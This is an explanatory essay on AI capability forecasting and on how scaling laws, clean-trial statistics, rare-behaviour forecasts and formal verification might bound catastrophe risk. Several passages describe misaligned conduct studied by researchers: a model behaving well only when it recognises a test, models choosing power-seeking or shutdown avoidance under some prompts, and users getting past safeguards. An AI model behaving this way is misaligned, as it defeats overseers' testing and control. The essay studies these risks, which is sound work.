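METR has no theory that implies the horizon must keep doubling. It chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown, and small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. Unlike the wartime physicists who extrapolated from small uranium spheres, METR doesn't know where its line has to end.

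### Algorithmic progress and the limits of loss laws

A scaling law describes how a model improves with more computing power when the training recipe stays the same. It is a much weaker guide to a sequence of released models, because developers keep changing the recipe. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. At about the same time, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that people often overestimate the amount.

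That ceiling is about 170 times the computing power that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. By Hoffmann's formula with corrected constants, splitting that increase equally between model size and data would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.88. This forecast is for a larger Chinchilla. Anthropic's models have different data and architectures, and developers have added long training stages that the formula leaves out.

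*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would achieve what took 3.6 × 10²⁶ two years earlier. A forecaster who plots ability against computing power therefore has to shift the curve every year, and errors in the size of the shift compound. If the true rate were fourfold, three years of progress would cut the operations needed by a factor of 64 instead of 216.

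Computing power still matters a great deal. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it for the experiments that find better algorithms. But limits or forecasts based on the size of the final training run can miss most of the improvement.

Loss reflects better algorithms as long as they improve pretraining. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a curve showing pretraining loss falling across several years of models. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above the best released Claude on a general index of ability. So loss and general ability still improve together. Outsiders who study only released models see this progress late.

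The more basic problem is that developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan says the loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on what reinforcement learning later teaches the model, such as how to solve science problems and write code.

### How predictable reinforcement learning is

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers have quickly increased the computing power they use for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

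Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) looking for a law like those for pretraining. They fitted this S-shaped curve to the pass rate, R, on mathematical problems:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If the pass rate starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the pass rate will be 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 47% after 20,000, 52% after 40,000 and 56% after 90,000.

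In their longest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the forecast. A larger model also followed its forecast from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Both forecasts predicted late training from early training, but they extended the data by a factor of two or three. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended its data by a factor of 10,000 and used small models to predict a much larger one.

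The fitted ceiling is the limit of one recipe, and a developer who finds a better recipe can exceed it. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Three repeats of the same recipe differed by only about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some recipes that did better at first had lower ceilings and fell behind later.

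Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, so the test closely resembled the training. They also saw a steady trend on the separate AIME competition. But with small training batches, scores on other tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising, so an accurate forecast of that pass rate would have been a poor guide to the other scores.

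A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most projects' computing budgets. It compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly. Forecasts up to twice the computing power were highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but varied more for coding and planning, where training was noisier. Only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so the two laws eventually give different forecasts, and an excellent fit to early data can't show which is right.

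Ability also depends on how much computing power a model uses for each answer. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they reply. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on this working from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but approached a higher ceiling. A scaling law based only on pretraining leaves out the computing power used for each answer, which a user can change after the developer has finished training.

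### Smooth indexes and abrupt results

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which builds on the work of Ho and colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one number so that models can be compared despite these differences. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, item response theory, which exam boards also use. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing values so that the gaps between them best explain the scores. A model doesn't have to be tested on every benchmark, and old benchmarks can overlap with new ones to form a single long scale.

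The index averages away differences that matter in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the index, but Astra averaged 65% of the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, 17 points below Fable. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have predicted this gap, though its size may differ for other work because Epoch is one small employer. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, faults that a benchmark with a fixed answer may not reveal.

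Scores on a single test can also move much faster than any average. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026, while people could solve every puzzle. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so changing the software around the model added almost 30 points without further training. Nobody could have fitted a useful curve to the March scores, because they were all close to zero.

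The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw an even sharper change on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while both newer models did so in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven successes out of 11 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%, which is still far above zero.

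AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions will do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But the network was well secured and had no planted route in. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the new network: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

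The success counts don't show whether the underlying ability rose smoothly, since all-or-nothing scoring can hide partial progress. Time and cost are more informative about the two models that succeeded. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168. The newer model was almost three times as fast, an improvement the success rate could not show because the older model already had a perfect record. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and neither time nor cost would have provided any warning before the first success.

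### How far the trends carry

Time horizons come mainly from software tasks with automatic scoring. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore can't apply the 27-hour figure to other fields such as laboratory biology.

Tasks that require judgement show the same unevenness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress is likely to be quickest on the tasks that are easiest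 to put in a benchmark.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is already very large. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those ratios probably exaggerate the error. Naam uses horizons inferred from index scores rather than measured by METR, and real work is harder for a model partly because it depends on background knowledge that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. Even if the true ratio were 10, someone planning around the chart would be badly wrong about when AI could take over a given job.

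The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is accelerating the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If this is right, the pace of progress now depends partly on the models themselves. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

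Small differences in the slope soon lead to large differences in the forecast. From 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would grow to about 90 hours a year later if the doubling time returned to the old seven months. At the current rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If the pace doubled again, it would reach about 2,700 hours, more than a working year.

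## What a risk bound from scaling laws would require

Time horizons and benchmark trends give best estimates of how capable AI models will become, whereas Max Tegmark called in 2025 for AI companies to provide a "Compton constant", the probability of a catastrophe. Deriving this probability from a scaling law would require predicting loss from computing power, ability from loss, what the model tends to do from its ability, and harm in the world from its behaviour.

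### The chain from computing power to harm

The table lists the evidence for each link.

| Link | Fitted law | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to loss | Yes, for one training recipe at a time | 0.2% in the Delphi forecast |
| Loss to score on an existing test | Yes, for some tests | About 4 points on average in the ladder study, far more on some tests elsewhere |
| Loss to an ability nobody has tested | None known | None |
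| Ability to what the model tends to do | None known, though researchers have fitted laws to rare behaviour in finished models | Often within a factor of ten for those laws |
| Behaviour to harm in the world | None known | None |

The last link rests only on expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that this is normal in risk management, and that decision-makers must work with rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a fair defence of acting on such probabilities, but it doesn't make them upper bounds.

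A forecast of harm needs every link, but a bound may need only one. For any single route to catastrophe:

P(harm) = P(ability) × P(use, given ability) × P(harm, given use)

None of these three factors can exceed 1, so showing that one of them is below three in a million is enough to bound their product at that level, even with the other two set to 1. LA-602 took a similar shortcut by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. The bounds for separate routes must be added, so ten routes at three in a million each give 30 in a million, and a route that nobody has listed has no bound.

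### Whether loss limits ability

LA-602 based its ceiling of 2 barns on the size of the nitrogen nucleus. The equivalent for a scaling law would be a maximum ability for any model with a given pretraining loss. No such maximum is known, and average loss can't supply one by itself. Suppose text about a dangerous skill makes up a fraction f of the test text, and the overall loss is L. No token can have a negative loss, so the average loss on the dangerous text must be between 0 and L/f. The upper limit restricts only how badly the model can predict that text. A limit on how well the model predicts it would require a lower limit above zero, but the lower limit is zero whatever the value of L. If L is 2 and f is one in a million, the range is 0 to 2 million.

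Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, but that doesn't limit what a model with a lower loss could do. It also doesn't cover the abilities that reinforcement learning adds after pretraining.

There are mathematical limits on what AI can do, but they don't depend on loss. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under its formal definitions, a system can't be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence at once. A safe system never makes a false claim, a trusted system is one that people assume to be safe, and an artificial general intelligence always matches or exceeds human capability. The result restricts systems that never make false claims, so it leaves out the systems that a risk bound most needs to cover.

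Without a ceiling, a developer can test for a dangerous ability directly and argue that the model lacks it. This is one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of high-risk systems to provide safety cases with quantified guarantees, based on tests, theory or both. An argument from inability is attractive because if the model can't help to build a weapon, the developer doesn't need to establish whether it would be inclined to.

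Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning in its 2023 scale of AI Safety Levels, which Dalrymple and colleagues summarise. Models at level 2 might show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons, but their risks seemed limited because the information was unreliable, impractical or little better than what a search engine would find.

A model's failure on a test is evidence that it lacks an ability only if the testers brought out everything the model could do. Fine-tuning, hints and better software around a model can bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. The argument that a model lacks an ability also has to be made again for each model. A safety case based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to break into AISI's hardest simulated network might have been sound, but it would not have applied to GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded.

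### Counting clean trials

Developers can also try to put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves, whatever its abilities, by running it many times and counting failures. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If no failures occur, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate, known as the "rule of three". In drug safety, regulators require this bound for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

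A bound of three in a million requires a million trials without a failure. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 4.7 in a million.

Public safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that no failures on 520 harmful requests gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest test set it reviews has 2,100 requests, which lowers the bound to 0.14%. A model that fails on one in a thousand requests would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a common set of 313 requests. Reducing that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 requests.

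The bound also applies to one trial, but society faces the total risk over all uses. At three failures per million queries, a million queries a day would produce three failures a day on average. To keep the chance of any failure in a billion queries below three in a million, the rate per query would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and showing this would take 10¹⁵ trials without a failure. Nobody can run such trials for a global catastrophe, so testers have to count lesser failures and estimate how often one would lead to disaster. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) similarly concludes that a clean record limits the risk of an AI agent's whole campaign "only through a model of what failures cost".

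Aviation engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. If ten thousand copies ran at once, the first failure among them would still take an average of 114 years.

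They also tried extrapolating from the failure rate, which falls each time programmers fix a bug. On a logarithmic scale, the decline often looks like a straight line. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted line implied that 23 fixes would make the program reliable enough, but the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear, so nobody could check the prediction. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

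Far fewer tests are needed if safeguards fail independently. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail together. If their failures are independent, about 870 clean tests of each are enough to bound the risk at three in a million with 95% confidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* describes a bound that doesn't assume independence. It depends on the total number of tests, so each safeguard would need 500,000 clean tests to reach the same level. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. Two AI models trained on much the same text seem at least as likely as those programs to share blind spots.

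### When the trials are not representative

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future use, and AI breaks this assumption in several ways. For example, further training can change a model's behaviour, so a million clean trials apply only to the version tested, and the count should start again for the next version. Developers now release new models every few weeks or months.

New uses can invalidate a risk bound even if the model stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in. By the rule of three, its failure rate is probably below three per million miles on similar roads. But if other drivers get used to these vehicles and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold. People who want to misuse a model are an extreme case, since they search for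 its weaknesses instead of sampling at random. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

Clean trials would be weaker evidence if the model could tell when it was being tested. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99.9% of them. A million clean trials then count as a thousand, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from three in a million to 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound on its failure rate elsewhere. Testers can correct for this only if they know what share of tests the model recognises. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as a basic weakness of empirical testing, because a model could pick up on features that occur only in tests.

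Better statistics can solve part of the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have never seen. The bound stays valid no matter when they stop testing. The experiment drew 3,000 sessions at random from a population of 4,961 and repeated this 1,000 times. Because the whole population was known, the true chance of a new kind of failure could be calculated exactly. These draws were representative by design, but a developer about to release a model can't draw at random from its future users.

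### Forecasting rare behaviours

Even when tests are representative, the worst behaviour may be too rare to show up in them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a scaling law for this problem that uses the number of queries in place of computing power.

A model samples its answers at random, so a query it usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. This chance is called the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it even if they never see a harmful answer, because the model assigns a probability to any text they choose. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain one with a higher probability.

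If Q is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, their law is:

−log Q = c × n^(−k)

They fit the constants c and k to the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then extend the line. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.03% chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. The natural logarithm of the chance has halved, from about −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a chance of about 14%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 37%. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, predicts a law of this form for a broad class of distributions.

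Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and put them to four Anthropic models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted the whole distribution had an average error of a factor of about 250.

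They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The predicted highest probability of such a choice was off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers may not match what it would do in practice.

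The method produces forecasts rather than upper bounds. Its misuse forecasts were too low 34% of the time and had no error ranges. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. The longest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would be a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour.

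Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the restriction to one harmful sentence. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered version is 1,000 times more likely to produce counts as a thousandth of an answer. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

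Their results also show that a single harmless answer proves little. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Innocuous rewording mattered even more. For one request about spreading xenophobia, it raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

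This sensitivity makes it risky to apply an estimate to queries that differ from those tested. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst results on unseen queries well, but they had split a pool of reworded requests at random, so the unseen queries resembled the tested ones. They also used models that don't write out their reasoning, asked single questions, and relied on another AI model to judge which answers were harmful.

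### World models and cautious theories

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can ever justify high confidence. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may rule out harm or set an upper limit on its probability.

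In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what such a limit could look like when nobody knows which world model is correct. They consider a set of models that includes the correct one. Averaging the models' predictions could miss a danger that only one model predicts. The highest risk that any model predicts can't understate the true risk, because the correct model is in the set.

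The formal version gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights as evidence arrives. The committee then consists of every theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. Bengio and colleagues prove that the highest risk predicted by this group is an upper bound on the true risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as:

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

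The bound can therefore fail with probability δ. For an overall limit of three in a million, δ could hardly exceed one in a million. If the true theory started with a weight of one in a thousand, α would have to be below one in a billion. The committee would then include very improbable theories, at least one of which might predict disaster from almost anything.

A small experiment showed this trade-off. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. When α was small, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were common.

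This is the closest thing in AI research to the reasoning in LA-602, since both take the worst value that the evidence allows. But the bound holds only if the true theory is on the list, just as LA-602's conclusion held only if the air had no other way to burn. Bengio and colleagues also leave problems open, including how to calculate the weights for realistic theories and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate.

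Critics think the world model is the hardest part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the *Perseverance* Mars lander, but this couldn't guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a world model doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out what could go wrong.

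*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the guaranteed safe AI project, argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong in the dangerous direction. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor could then compare the predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. LA-602 supports this reply, because its cross-section was deliberately exaggerated and the conclusion still held. But Konopinski and his colleagues were exaggerating one number in a process they otherwise understood well. The method looks promising for railways or aircraft controls. For a general-purpose chatbot, the world model would have to cover everything people might do with the chatbot's answers, and nobody has shown how to put a useful limit on that.

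### The chance that the argument is wrong

A bound also has to allow for mistakes in the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion is really giving the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

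P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument limits the risk of disaster to at most three in a million but has a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in 100. The possibility that the argument is unsound adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or ten in a million, to the risk. That is more than three times the calculated risk, and it brings the total to about 13 in a million. The table gives the totals for other levels of reliability.

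| Chance that the argument is unsound | Added risk, per million | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 103 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4 |

A one in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a model error is the lithium-7 explanation of Castle Bravo, which Los Alamos has since rejected, so even a careful paper on this subject can contain a mistake.

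Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They thought its safety report should not settle whether it was safe, and they support this with the history of an earlier collider at Brookhaven in New York. A 1999 analysis put the chance that the Brookhaven machine would produce a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, partly because the Earth and stars have survived many natural collisions. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected limit was even lower than the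 original, so the conclusion still held, but the original argument had not justified it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Hardly anyone could be that sure of an argument, so with an estimate this small, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

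Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a near-zero risk estimate is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost every other possible value is higher. They accept that no argument can eliminate the possibility of error, but a second, independent argument can greatly reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. LA-602 had some protection of this kind, because it also argued that no bomb could heat enough air.

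The formula is harder to apply to AI because nobody has a good estimate of how likely disaster would be if a safety argument failed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people propose for AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny". If the chance of disaster after such a failure were one in ten instead of one in 100, an argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of being unsound would add 100 in a million to the risk. Independent arguments would also be hard to find if all the available ones relied on the same tests of the same model.

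### Thresholds, forecasts and margins in current rules

Current rules don't require developers to prove a limit on the chance of catastrophe. The European Union treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that the threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025 and may change.

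The 10²⁵-operation threshold will probably have to be lowered. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model from July 2025 with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years. The last figure is about half of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need scrutiny, since computing power is easy to measure and helps to predict ability, but a model below it isn't necessarily safe.

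Developers of models above the threshold can follow a Code of Practice that the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce risk, unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. They also treat evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life, which suits arguments from inability because a new version of the model can overturn them.

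METR has published an example company safety framework based on the Code, with sections on safety margins and forecasts. A safety margin here is the gap between the ability level at which a model would be dangerous and the level at which the developer takes precautions. Trends in released models give a rough idea of how large the margin should be.

Suppose a developer tests for a dangerous ability every six months and measures it by time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of about 3.2 between tests. The measurement could also be too low by a factor of 2.3. To cover both, the developer would have to act when the measured horizon was about a seventh of the dangerous level. A margin of four would be too small even if progress didn't speed up.
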